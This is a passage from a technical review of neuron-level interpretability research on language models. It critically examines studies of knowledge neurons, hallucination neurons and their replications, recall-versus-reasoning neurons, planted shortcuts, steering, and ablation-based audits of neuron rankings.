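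Next, they looked for layers that the model could skip. They passed Merkel's representation through only some of the layers and gave the others activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the answer stayed "German", the skipped layers weren't needed. The remaining layers form a path, and the search skipped as many layers as possible at each step. Path length averaged 5.9 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial embedding, so the typical fact came from several layers.

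Finally, when they let the search end at a later layer, it found a different working path for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of facts, the early part of one path could also be joined to the later part of the other.

Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains why localisation and editing disagree, since an edit can work by disrupting a step the answer depends on, even if the fact isn't stored there. Redundancy could also explain why zeroing a few neurons often lowers an answer's probability without changing the answer.

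But the alternative paths appear only under intervention, and Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models use them in normal runs. Pruning image classifiers raised the same problem because a pruned network could reproduce an output through neurons that had been inactive. The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received an earlier copy of Merkel's representation instead of Gates's, the paths in Llama ended on average at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9. Because the experiments treat each layer as a unit, they can't show how many of its neurons a fact needs.

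### What defenders can still claim

Defenders of knowledge neurons can point out that later work does not directly contradict the original measurements in BERT. In those measurements, small sets of neurons affected the model's predictions of particular facts more than sets chosen by activation did, and facts from different relations shared almost no neurons. The strongest contrary result comes from one layer of a different model.

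Another argument for attribution is that it helps with editing. *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons* (2025) trains only the neurons that contribute most to a fact and freezes most of the other parameters. Its edits carried over to related prompts and preserved unrelated facts well compared with earlier methods based on fine-tuning. Attribution can be useful in this way even if the neurons don't store the fact.

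The best recent evidence for neurons with a narrow factual role concerns people, places and other entities. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes a search for "entity cells", neurons that are consistently active across varied prompts about one entity. In seven models, most of these neurons were in early layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing an entity's cell stopped the model from recalling facts about that entity but didn't affect its recall of facts about other entities. For most entities, activating a single cell was enough to make the model recall correct facts, even when the prompt didn't mention the entity. The causal effects varied between model families, so the result may not hold in general.

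These experiments test necessity and also sufficiency, the test that Balogh's transplants failed. But these experiments support a different claim from the one made in 2021. An entity cell for Ireland affects everything the model recalls about the country, so it may only identify Ireland, with later layers supplying Dublin. To show that the cell stores the capital, a researcher would have to change the model's answer by editing the cell's weights. The new answer would have to hold across many phrasings, and the edit could not change what the model recalls about Ireland's language or continent.

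## Hallucination neurons and their replication

Language models often give plausible but false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. In December 2025, Gao, Chen and colleagues reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons are enough to predict when it will hallucinate. They linked the same neurons to over-compliance, a tendency to go along with a prompt at the expense of truth or safety.

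Researchers looking for knowledge neurons estimated how much each neuron affected an answer. Gao and colleagues instead trained a classifier to detect wrong answers from neuron activity, then selected the neurons the classifier relied on.

### How the search works

1. Ask the model general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, ten times each with random sampling. Keep 1,000 questions that it always answers correctly and 1,000 that it always answers wrongly without declining to answer.
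2. Have another model, GPT-4o, mark the tokens that contain the answer itself, leaving out words such as "The answer is".
3. Measure how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output, and average this over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens.
4. Train a linear classifier on these averages. Answer tokens from wrong responses get the label 1. Answer tokens from correct responses get 0, as do the other tokens from both kinds of response.
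5. Keep the neurons with positive weights in the classifier.

The measure in step 3 is called CETT. If neuron $j$ has activation $k_j$ and output vector $v_j$, then

$$\text{CETT}_j = \frac{\|k_j v_j\|}{\|\sum_i k_i v_i\|}$$

This is only loosely a share, because the values need not sum to 1. Two contributions at right angles with lengths 3 and 4 add up to a vector of length 5, so their "shares" are 0.6 and 0.8, which sum to 1.4. Gao and colleagues describe CETT as a measure of causal efficacy, but like raw activation, it does not measure what later layers do with the neuron's output.

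The classifier is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$ to the training loss, where $\theta_j$ is the weight on neuron $j$. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to maximise the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA accuracy when the selected neurons are suppressed. This favours neurons that can be suppressed without lowering the model's TriviaQA accuracy.

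The labels in step 4 may also lead the classifier to select neurons that have nothing to do with errors. Suppose a neuron is active on every answer, right or wrong, and inactive on all other tokens. A quarter of all training examples have the label 1, but half of the examples where this neuron is active do. The classifier may therefore give the neuron a positive weight, although its activity doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The notes published with the code recommend leaving out the non-answer tokens if the only aim is to detect hallucinations as accurately as possible.

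### Prediction and scaling

Gao and colleagues tested the classifier on single responses to new TriviaQA questions and on NQ-Open (questions from web searches) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). According to a later replication, accuracy exceeded the baseline by about 15 percentage points on TriviaQA and BioASQ and 11 on NQ-Open. The classifiers also predicted hallucinations better than chance in the six models' base versions, before instruction tuning, which suggests that the predictive signal arises during pretraining.

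To test causation, they multiplied the selected neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 and measured how often the model accepted a false premise, adopted false information from a supplied text, abandoned a correct answer when the user expressed doubt, or complied with a harmful request. These rates generally rose with the factor, though not always steadily. In Gemma 3 4B, the rate of abandoning correct answers rose and then fell.

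These tests measure over-compliance, so they don't show that suppressing the neurons makes answers to ordinary questions more accurate. Gao and colleagues conclude that simple suppression or amplification isn't enough to control hallucination.

### The replication

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and its medical counterpart, MedGemma 4B. Each model has 34 layers of 10,240 MLP neurons, or 348,160 in total. They used 2,000 questions from each of the same three datasets and trained a new classifier for each combination of model and dataset.

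The classifiers selected between two and nine neurons. Cavus and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With Gemma, AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. MedGemma scored slightly lower on all three. Without retraining, the Gemma classifier trained on TriviaQA reached 0.868 on BioASQ and 0.721 on NQ-Open. The neurons clearly predict hallucination. Cavus and colleagues also write that some of their results exceed the original ones, but they compare AUROC with accuracy, which is a different measure.

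They then ran five diagnostics, numbered D1 to D5. D4 is the intervention test, which used 500 held-out questions and five random seeds. These are the models' accuracies:

| Condition | Gemma, TriviaQA | MedGemma, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons suppressed | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

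Cavus and colleagues conclude that suppression has a significant effect beyond that of suppressing random neurons. Accuracy was lower with suppression than in the random control, by 1.0 point for Gemma and 2.7 for MedGemma. But their significance tests (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026) compare suppression with the unmodified model, not with the control. For MedGemma, the control differed from the unmodified model by 1.8 points, twice as much as suppression did. The evidence for an effect specific to the targeted neurons is therefore weaker than the p-values suggest.

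Suppressing these neurons lowered accuracy, which is also surprising, because accuracy should have risen if they caused wrong answers. It may have fallen because Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, including those with negative weights, which are more active when the answer is correct. Suppressing the positive-weight and negative-weight neurons separately would show whether this explains the drop.

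### Why L1 drops one of two similar neurons

The other diagnostics ask whether the search had to return these particular neurons. A least-squares version of the classifier shows why it might not. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the activities of two neurons and $y$ the label, all scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. We choose the weights that minimise

$$\tfrac12\,\text{mean}\,(y - w_1x_1 - w_2x_2)^2 + \lambda\,(|w_1| + |w_2|)$$

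Suppose the neurons have a correlation of 0.98 with each other, and correlations of 0.50 and 0.49 with the label. Let $\lambda = 0.1$. Using neuron 1 alone gives $w_1 = 0.50 - 0.10 = 0.40$. What remains unexplained has a covariance with neuron 2 of

$$0.49 - 0.98 \times 0.40 = 0.098$$

This is below the penalty of 0.1, so adding neuron 2 would increase the penalty more than it improves the fit, and its weight stays at zero. In another sample, the correlations with the label might be 0.49 and 0.50, and the same calculation would keep neuron 2 and drop neuron 1. With 400 answers, the standard error of the difference between the two correlations is about 0.01, so this reversal could easily happen by chance.

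An L2 penalty adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ instead. It gives weights of 0.28 and 0.20 in the first sample, and 0.20 and 0.28 in the second. It keeps both neurons because splitting a weight between them makes the sum of squares smaller. According to the original code notes, L2 classifiers are typically 1–3% more accurate, and L1 should be used only to obtain a sparse set.

### Testing whether the neurons are unique

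These are the results of D1 to D3 for Gemma. The TriviaQA row comes from a separate run that selected ten neurons.

| Dataset | D1: highly correlated with an unselected neuron | D2: overlap between resamples | D3: also among the top neurons under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
| BioASQ | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 2 of 8 |
| NQ-Open | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0 of 4 |

D1 counts a selected neuron if its correlation with at least one unselected neuron is above 0.7 or below −0.7. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 met this threshold, but a correlation of 0.7 doesn't make two neurons interchangeable. If the neurons in the example above had a correlation of 0.7, L1 would drop neuron 2 only if its correlation with the label were 0.38 or less. The strongest correlation Cavus and colleagues found was 0.973, close to the correlation in the example, so at least some of the selected neurons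 have near-duplicates.

D2 repeats the selection on five resampled training sets and, for each pair of selections, divides the number of neurons in both by the number in either. For two sets of ten, a value of 0.47 means they share six or seven neurons. That is far more than expected by chance, but several neurons still change from sample to sample. D3 shows that L1 and L2 rank the neurons very differently, as we would expect if L2 spreads a weight over many similar neurons.

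D5 compares the neurons selected on different datasets and models. In Gemma, the TriviaQA set shared four neurons with the BioASQ set and one with the NQ-Open set, while the BioASQ and NQ-Open sets shared none. Three of Gemma's TriviaQA neurons were also among MedGemma's BioASQ neurons. One of the three, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was in Gemma's BioASQ set too, which makes it a good candidate for ablation on its own, a test Cavus and colleagues haven't yet run.

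They conclude that the search finds part of a larger group of correlated neurons that carry information about hallucination. The results support this better than the idea that a few particular neurons encode it, because the classifiers transferred between datasets even when the selected sets of neurons didn't overlap.

### Information carried and information used

Even a neuron selected in every sample might carry information about errors without contributing to them. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested this distinction on grammar in a multilingual version of BERT. They treated each of the 768 coordinates of a word's representation in a layer as a neuron, and ranked these neurons for attributes such as tense and gender in three ways: with a linear probe, with a probe that assumes normally distributed activations (the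 Gaussian probe), and by the difference in mean activation between, say, masculine and feminine words.

They found that a probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of its ranking. In some cases, the Gaussian probe did better with randomly chosen neurons than the linear probe did with its own top neurons. To find out which neurons BERT used, they shifted the top-ranked ones from their mean for one value of an attribute, $q(z)$, towards their mean for another, $q(z')$:

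$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\,\big(q(z')_j - q(z)_j\big)$$

Here $h_j$ is the neuron's value, and the step size $\alpha_j$ is larger for higher-ranked neurons. A successful shift changes only the attribute, for example by turning "makes" into "made". For grammatical number in Spanish, changing 80 last-layer neurons chosen by the difference-in-means ranking succeeded for 40% of predictions. Changing 140 neurons chosen by the Gaussian ranking succeeded for 16%, although the Gaussian probe was usually more accurate than the difference-in-means probe.

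Shifting the activations of 50 neurons for Spanish gender changed the gender and nothing else in 37% of predictions, while setting them to zero never did. Zeroing neurons can therefore fail to show that the model uses them.

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) zeroed hallucination neurons in three models. The hallucination rate changed by 0.19 percentage points, which wasn't significant (p = 0.316). Tripling these neurons' activations had no significant effect either.

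Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tried several interventions on four models answering medical questions. One intervention shifted activations along the difference between their averages on wrong and correct answers. In 16 combinations of model and dataset, targeted changes never did significantly better than the controls. Some of the tests had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers and could have missed an effect, but the larger tests showed no advantage either.

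Vankadaru and colleagues also report that 500 random neurons from one layer detect hallucination about as well as selected ones, with an AUROC of 0.763 compared with 0.767 in PMC-LLaMA-7B. They take this as evidence that the signal is spread over many neurons. However, these scores pool four datasets whose hallucination rates in that model range from 7% to 75%. The published counts imply that a detector using only the source dataset of each question would have an AUROC of about 0.76. The random neurons may therefore mostly be detecting the type of question. This is less of a concern for Llama 3.1 8B, where detection also worked well within each dataset.

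### What the original authors can reply

The replication confirmed Gao and colleagues' main claim, which was about prediction. That claim didn't require the selected neurons to be the only ones carrying the signal. A neuron with near-duplicates can still affect the output, so unstable selection doesn't refute the effects on over-compliance.

The original team can also object that the replication didn't repeat their intervention. Cavus and colleagues measured accuracy on factual questions instead of compliance, doubled activations where the original study scaled them by up to a factor of three, and changed nine neurons or fewer. They used one fixed penalty strength and tested only two closely related 4B models. They also counted refusals as incorrect, so the hallucinated group could include a question that the model declined ten times. The original procedure excluded such questions.

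These replies don't justify the stronger claim in *H-Neurons* that the neurons "encode a general tendency toward generating compliant responses". As with knowledge neurons, an effect on the output doesn't show what the neurons encode. Applying the same scaling to unselected neurons with similar activity would help test the claim. If neurons highly correlated with the selected ones had the same effect, the tendency would belong to the whole correlated group. If neurons matched only for layer and CETT also had it, the effect wouldn't be specific to hallucination neurons.

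### Several causes under one label

The search also assumes that wrong answers have enough in common for one classifier to recognise them. *HACK* (2025) separates hallucinations by whether the model has the knowledge it needs and by how certain it is. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when someone rephrases the question from errors that persist.

The filter in *H-Neurons* doesn't separate these cases, because a model passes it whether it gives the same wrong answer ten times or makes ten different wrong guesses. Asking ten times in the same words also can't show whether another wording would have produced the right answer. A single classifier trained on all these errors will tend to favour neurons common to several causes, much as a class average does.

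Some evidence suggests that the causes differ inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that when a hallucination draws on real associations with the subject, the model processes it much like a correct answer. Hallucinations without such associations arise differently and are easier to detect. If so, a hallucination detector may partly measure whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and it would miss errors that come from recalling the wrong thing.

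Vaddi and Vaddi found that classifiers trained in one of six domains averaged an AUROC of 0.783 in that domain and 0.563 in the other five. They conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains. But the domains included sentiment in financial news and security flaws in code, where a "hallucination" is a wrong classification. If a model's errors are mostly false alarms, a classifier can predict them by detecting the answer "yes", and it will fail on a task where most errors are misses. That could also explain why some classifiers did worse than chance in a new domain.

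Errors in bibliographic references allow a closer comparison because they occur within one task. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes to detect wrong titles, authors, venues, years and DOIs in references written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The probes had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on their own field but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. To select neurons, Chen and colleagues combined an L1 penalty with a small L2 penalty, which helps keep correlated neurons together, and retained neurons selected in more than 60% of 20 resamples.

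Suppressing each field's neurons raised accuracy on that field from 76.3% to 82.8% for titles and from 17.5% to 23.7% for authors, but lowered it from 41.2% to 35.1% for venues. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so differences of six points could be due to chance. Quadrupling the title neurons' activations cut title accuracy to 4.7%, but it also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%. Amplification that strong may have disrupted the model as a whole, and the experiment did not amplify random neurons for comparison.

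## Neurons said to separate recall, shortcuts and reasoning

A language model might answer a maths question by working it out, by remembering the answer from its training data, or by relying on a clue that happened to go with that answer in training. In several studies, researchers claim to have found neurons specific to one of these processes. Testing such a claim requires inputs that change which process the model uses but little else, and some studies come much closer to this than others.

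### Recall prompts and reasoning prompts

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts, and recorded its activations at the last token of each. Their abstract also lists LLaMA-3 and Mistral, but they describe results only for Qwen and leave the other two for future work.

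Some of the reasoning prompts were linguistics puzzles, in which the model had to work out the grammar of a language such as Chickasaw from a few translated sentences. Others were each paired with a recall prompt based on the same fact. For example, the model had to name the capital of France in the recall version. In the reasoning version, it had to name the continent Paris is in, given a sentence beginning with "If" that included the facts that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe.

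They scored each neuron by

$$S_i = |P_i(\text{recall}) - P_i(\text{reasoning})|$$

where $P_i$ is the neuron's firing frequency. They called a neuron task-specific if its activations differed significantly between the two groups ($p < 10^{-4}$) and the group means were more than one standard deviation apart. Nearly a third of the MLP neurons passed, with clusters around layer 4 for recall and layer 22 for reasoning.

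They then disabled the layers, attention heads and neurons that favoured one task, and measured the change in accuracy:

| Components disabled | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall-selective | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning-selective | −3% | −14% |
| Random, same number | −2% | −2% |

This is better evidence than the firing scores, because each intervention mainly affected one task and the random control had little effect. But it doesn't show what the neurons contribute, since layers and heads were disabled along with them. The test is also small, with only 30 prompts per task, so a 15-point drop is four or five answers.

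The results for whole layers don't fit the proposed division very well either. Fartale and colleagues place reasoning mainly in layers 17 to 27, but their cross-validated list has only three reasoning layers (1, 2 and 18) and 15 recall layers, one of them as late as layer 25.

### How wording can imitate a route

A difference in wording could produce the same firing scores. Suppose one neuron fires whenever the prompt contains "if", and another fires whenever the model combines two facts. The first two rows of this table follow the original design, and the last two add the missing combinations:

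| Prompt | "If" neuron | Inference neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, without "if" | silent | silent |
| Reasoning, with "if" | fires | fires |
| Recall, with "if" ("If you know it, name the capital of France") | fires | silent |
| Reasoning, without "if" (the facts as separate sentences) | silent | fires |

On the first two kinds of prompt, both neurons have the maximum score of 1. With equal numbers of all four kinds, the "if" neuron fires on half of the prompts for each task and its score drops to 0, while the inference neuron still scores 1. More prompts of the first two kinds wouldn't separate the two neurons, and neither would cross-validation or a stricter significance threshold, because "if" would still predict the task perfectly.

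The prompt labels are also uncertain. A model can answer the question about Paris by recalling that Paris is in Europe, or by copying "Europe" from the prompt, so a "reasoning" prompt may not require any reasoning.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, measured how much of such a split wording could explain. He took 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions, matched the two groups for length, and recorded the hidden state of Qwen3-0.6B at the end of each prompt. He then classified the prompts by their position along a single direction, the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states, and compared this with other classifiers:

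| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 99.75% | 1.00 |
| Probe on all 1,024 coordinates | 99.75% | 1.00 |
| Word frequencies | 96.0% | 0.991 |
| Prompt length | 64.8% | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on random labels | 48.8% | 0.48 |

The word-frequency classifier doesn't use the language model, yet it separates the groups almost perfectly. Nabi argues that the hidden states still contain more information than the vocabulary does, but the gap in accuracy is 15 of the 400 prompts. A fuller description of the wording might close it, since word frequencies ignore word order. He also argues that a single direction captures the distinction, because it did as well as the full probe. But the single direction already had a perfect AUROC, so the full probe couldn't have done better.

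Nabi makes no causal claim and warns against reading the direction as a "reasoning neuron". He also found that the direction changed when the model was trained further by reinforcement learning on maths problems. The new direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the old one, although the groups remained just as easy to separate.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested the wording explanation on sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons. They selected the features in a similar way, by comparing activations on reasoning text and ordinary text. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate it into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the selected features became more active, depending on the model, layer and dataset, though this includes features with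 only a small response.

For 248 of the features that didn't respond, another model, Gemini 3 Pro, searched for counterexamples: ordinary text that activated the feature and paraphrased reasoning that didn't. No feature passed. The test is severe, with up to ten rounds of searching per feature, and the result would be more convincing if a feature already known to track reasoning had passed.

Some features seem to survive a change of wording. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the verbal cues from passages in which a model backtracks, a sparse autoencoder trained on longer chunks of text still detected 66% of the passages. Two token-level autoencoders detected under 5%.

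### Holding the input nearly fixed

Better designs use almost the same input for both routes. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-2 on puzzles where each name always had the same colour. In a new puzzle, the statements might imply that Vicky is crimson although she was always red in training, so the answer shows whether the model used the context or its memory. They reordered the statements and kept pairs where one order led to the memorised answer and the other to the answer from context.

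Their "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's output, not hidden MLP units. Shifting the coordinates that differed most between the two behaviours changed 83.7% of memorised answers to the colour implied by the context. The opposite shift produced the memorised colour in only 35.8% of cases. The shift was the same for every puzzle, so it couldn't have supplied "crimson", and the model must have taken the colour from the statements. This is good evidence that the shift changed which route determined the answer, but the coordinates might only select between the two routes rather than carry out either one.

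A second task, adding four numbers, is harder to interpret because the memorised answers were special tokens instead of numbers. The selected coordinates may therefore indicate only which type of answer the model is about to give.

### Patching between versions of a model

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) compared an early and a final copy of the same model on identical inputs. They trained a small transformer on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had wrong answers. The model first learned to add, and at that stage it gave the correct sums even for the mislabelled examples. Later it memorised the wrong answers, while still adding new numbers correctly.

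To find the neurons responsible, they copied activations from the early model into the final one, one neuron at a time. One of the mislabelled examples was 3536 + 4028, labelled 6108 instead of 7564. The most influential neuron for this example normally fires for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activation on this input was 2.07 in the early model and 0.18 in the final one, although its overall firing pattern had hardly changed. Du and colleagues call this an "outlier heuristic", because the neuron's response changes for a memorised example while its general rule for addition stays the same.

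This exception would hardly change a class average. If the neuron's activation changed on only one of the 2,000 mislabelled examples, its mean over them would move by less than 0.001.

Patching in activations from a model with different weights might simply disrupt the final model, so it is important to check the effect on ordinary additions. Du and colleagues found that patching all the neurons in a higher layer badly impaired the memorised answers but only slightly affected ordinary additions.

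The final model also seems to keep computing the correct sum before overriding it. At the second-to-last layer, the model's internal state pointed to the correct first digit for about half of the mislabelled examples and to the memorised digit for about a tenth. By the last layer, the memorised digit had almost completely replaced the correct one.

Another experiment used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", where the model must first identify the mentor. Removing information about the mentor from the hidden state also made the model worse at producing wrong answers it had memorised, which in principle don't need that information. In these models, producing memorised answers relies on the steps used for reasoning, so dividing the neurons into "memory" and "reasoning" would misdescribe them. Recalling a capital city may work differently, because the model has no general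 rule for computing it.

Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, patched between versions of a much larger model to study contamination, where a model has seen test questions in training. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on data that included five copies of half the test questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Replacing the activations of about 5,000 neurons with those of the original model lowered accuracy on these questions from 80.0% to 30.2%. In a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, accuracy rose slightly, from 20.2% to 21.5%.

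Zhu and colleagues call these "shortcut neurons", but they chose them partly for this effect. Their score is higher for neurons whose patching harms a contaminated model but not an uncontaminated one. They also measured causal effects for blocks of 512 adjacent neurons, so the score can't show which neurons in a block matter.

Patching in the original model's activations can also undo legitimate learning. The accuracy of a model that had seen only GSM8K's official training questions fell from 35.0% to 28.5% after patching. Zhu and colleagues think the model had learned to exploit the format of the questions, but patching may have removed some real skill. The same model's accuracy on another set of maths problems rose from 39.9% to 45.2% after patching, which supports their explanation.

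*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that scaling selected MLP neurons up or down in Qwen 2.5 strengthened or weakened the model's use of memorised benchmark answers.

### A planted shortcut in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, created the shortcut themselves, so they knew what to look for. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews, planting one actor's name (the "good" actor) only in positive reviews and another's (the "bad" actor) only in negative ones. The names appeared in only about 0.3% of the training reviews. Even so, the "bad" actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84.1% to 54.3%, and the "good" actor's name lowered it on negative reviews from 69.9% to 33.4%.

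To trace the effect, they compared each review with a copy in which a random name of the same length and gender replaced the actor's. Patching pointed to a few attention heads in the last two layers, mainly one in the final layer. MLP layers had no significant direct effect on the answer, but they contributed indirectly, especially the first one, by processing the name before the heads read it. A search limited to neurons with a direct effect on the output would therefore have missed this shortcut.

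Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that these heads push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review. "Before" refers to the order of the text, since the heads are in the last layers. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so any evidence the heads take from the position of the actor's name can't reflect later text. Other components can still add evidence from the full review, so the heads bias the decision but don't fully determine it.

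Two interventions support this account. In the first, transferring the shortcut's activations into positive reviews with a random name lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 72.1%. The "bad" actor's name itself lowered it to 63.5%, so the traced route accounts for a little over half of the effect. In the second, disabling the heads reduced the average accuracy drop caused by the misleading names from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point.

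The "good" actor's name still caused a drop of 11.3 points, compared with 0.8 for the "bad" actor's. Eshuijs and colleagues had located the heads using only the "bad" actor, so the "good" actor's name may also act through components they didn't find.

### Does steering reveal a reasoning mechanism?

Some researchers argue that neurons are part of reasoning because changing them improves a model's answers. In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems and averaged each neuron's activation over each solution. They kept neurons whose average was positive for correct solutions and negative for incorrect ones, or the reverse, and selected the 50 with the largest differences. When a separate classifier predicted that the model would fail on a new problem, they shifted these neurons towards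 their values for correct solutions.

They report gains of more than 13 percentage points on problems from AIME, an American maths competition. These are the numbers of problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved:

| Neurons steered | AIME 2024 (23 problems) | AIME 2025 (22 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 9 |
| The 50 selected | 14 | 12 |
| Chosen by a probe | 10 | 11 |
| Random | 8 | 6 |

Each gain amounts to three more problems solved. The method also improved accuracy on the other eight maths and coding benchmarks, usually by less, so the benefit is unlikely to be pure chance. On a larger set of 150 AIME problems, the number solved rose from 71 to 79.

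But small changes to the prompt had effects of similar size. Without the phrase "let's think step by step", the unsteered model solved 7 problems from 2024 instead of 11, and 11 from 2025 instead of 9. The gains from steering also depended on how the model chose its tokens. Dong and colleagues' usual setting was to pick the most probable next token each time, and steering a 4B version of Qwen3 then raised its scores by 9 and 14 points. When the model sampled its tokens with Qwen's official settings, the gains were only about one point. Steering may mainly correct a weakness of always choosing the most probable token.

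Comparing solutions to the same problem removes differences between questions, but correct and incorrect solutions still differ in wording. Ma and colleagues give the example of a feature that detects the word "wait". Steering it could make a model write "wait" more often and so change the rest of its answer, even if the feature plays no part in reasoning. Dong and colleagues found that steering didn't consistently lengthen answers, which makes it less likely that steering has its effect simply by making the model write more.

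The steering results show that these neurons can influence whether the model gets a problem right. To show that correct reasoning normally depends on them, researchers would need to suppress them on problems the model usually solves and check that factual recall still works. The selection method alone can't establish this, because it ranks neurons by how their activity correlates with success. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), a study of how models recall facts about computer networks, found that a correlational ranking and an ablation ranking agreed on the responsible neuron in only one of five models.

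## An audit of neuron rankings by removing the neurons

Most of the studies so far tested one or two rankings, each with its own model, task and intervention, so their results don't show which ranking method works best. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared seven selectors by removing the parts of a language model that each ranked lowest or highest. They first measured the damage to ordinary text prediction in five models, then tried to make four models refuse harmful requests by removing a small selection of parts.

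### Removing rows from either end

The unit in this audit is a row of a weight matrix. A layer that computes $y = Wx + b$ has one row of $W$ for each output value, and setting the row and its bias to zero fixes that value at zero. Doing this to a row of either the gate or the up matrix in an MLP sets one hidden neuron's activation to zero, because that activation is a product of one output from each matrix. Rows in the other matrices produce parts of the attention computation or coordinates of a layer's output. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 rows, and two-thirds of them are gate or up rows.

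The seven selectors score rows as follows:

- **Random** assigns arbitrary scores.
- **Magnitude** takes the mean absolute weight in the row.
- **Wanda** multiplies each weight by the typical size of its input and adds up the results.
- **Mean activation** takes the average absolute output.
- **LRP** and **integrated gradients** attribute the model's next-word predictions to rows.
- **Consensus** averages a row's ranks under LRP and integrated gradients.

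Eswar and colleagues computed the scores on 128 passages from Wikipedia. They then removed a growing share of the rows, starting from the bottom of each ranking or from the top, and measured perplexity on other passages. A good ranking should do little damage from the bottom and a lot from the top. They call the difference the validity gap:

$$\text{Gap}(k) = \text{PPL}(\text{top } k\% \text{ removed}) - \text{PPL}(\text{bottom } k\% \text{ removed})$$

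These are the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B at 30%. The unedited model has a perplexity of 10.6.

| Selector | Bottom 30% removed | Top 30% removed | Gap | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | −116,854 | 0.85 |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 | 615,995 | 2.7 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 790,875 | 6.7 |
| LRP | 830 | 8.32 million | 8.32 million | 10,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 1.40 million | 1.40 million | 14,300 |
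| Consensus | 66.1 | 1.54 million | 1.54 million | 23,300 |

Mean activation has a large gap, 930,749 − 139,874 = 790,875, but both perplexities are worse than uniform guessing. LLaMA-3.1 chooses among 128,256 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a perplexity of 128,256.

Subtracting the perplexities also hides differences at the bottom of the ranking. LRP's gap is six times as large as that of integrated gradients, although removing its "safe" rows leaves perplexity more than eight times as high as it is for integrated gradients. The last column avoids this by dividing the two perplexities, which is equivalent to comparing the model's average loss. By that measure, integrated gradients does slightly better than LRP.

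Mean activation fails mainly at the bottom of its ranking. Removing only the top 5% of rows by mean activation raised perplexity to 715,000, slightly more than the 653,000 for integrated gradients. Highly active rows therefore include some that are critical to the model's performance, but low activity is a poor sign that a row can be removed without much damage.

No ranking identified 30% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's rows that could be removed without a large loss of accuracy. The model averaged 67.1% on eight question-answering and reasoning tests before any removal. Its average fell to 38.3% after removal of the 30% of rows ranked lowest by integrated gradients, 29.2% after removal of those ranked lowest by LRP, and 31.6% after random removal. Although the model had much lower perplexity after LRP-based removal than after random removal, it was no more accurate on these tests.

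Attribution didn't always give the better ranking either. In Gemma-3-12B, removing the 10% of neurons ranked lowest by mean activation left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while removing the lowest 10% by integrated gradients raised it to 57.1. At 20%, integrated gradients did better, with a perplexity of 70.8 compared with tens of trillions for mean activation. Gemma 3 also processes images, so the first 10% may include neurons the model never uses for text.

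### Stable rankings that fail

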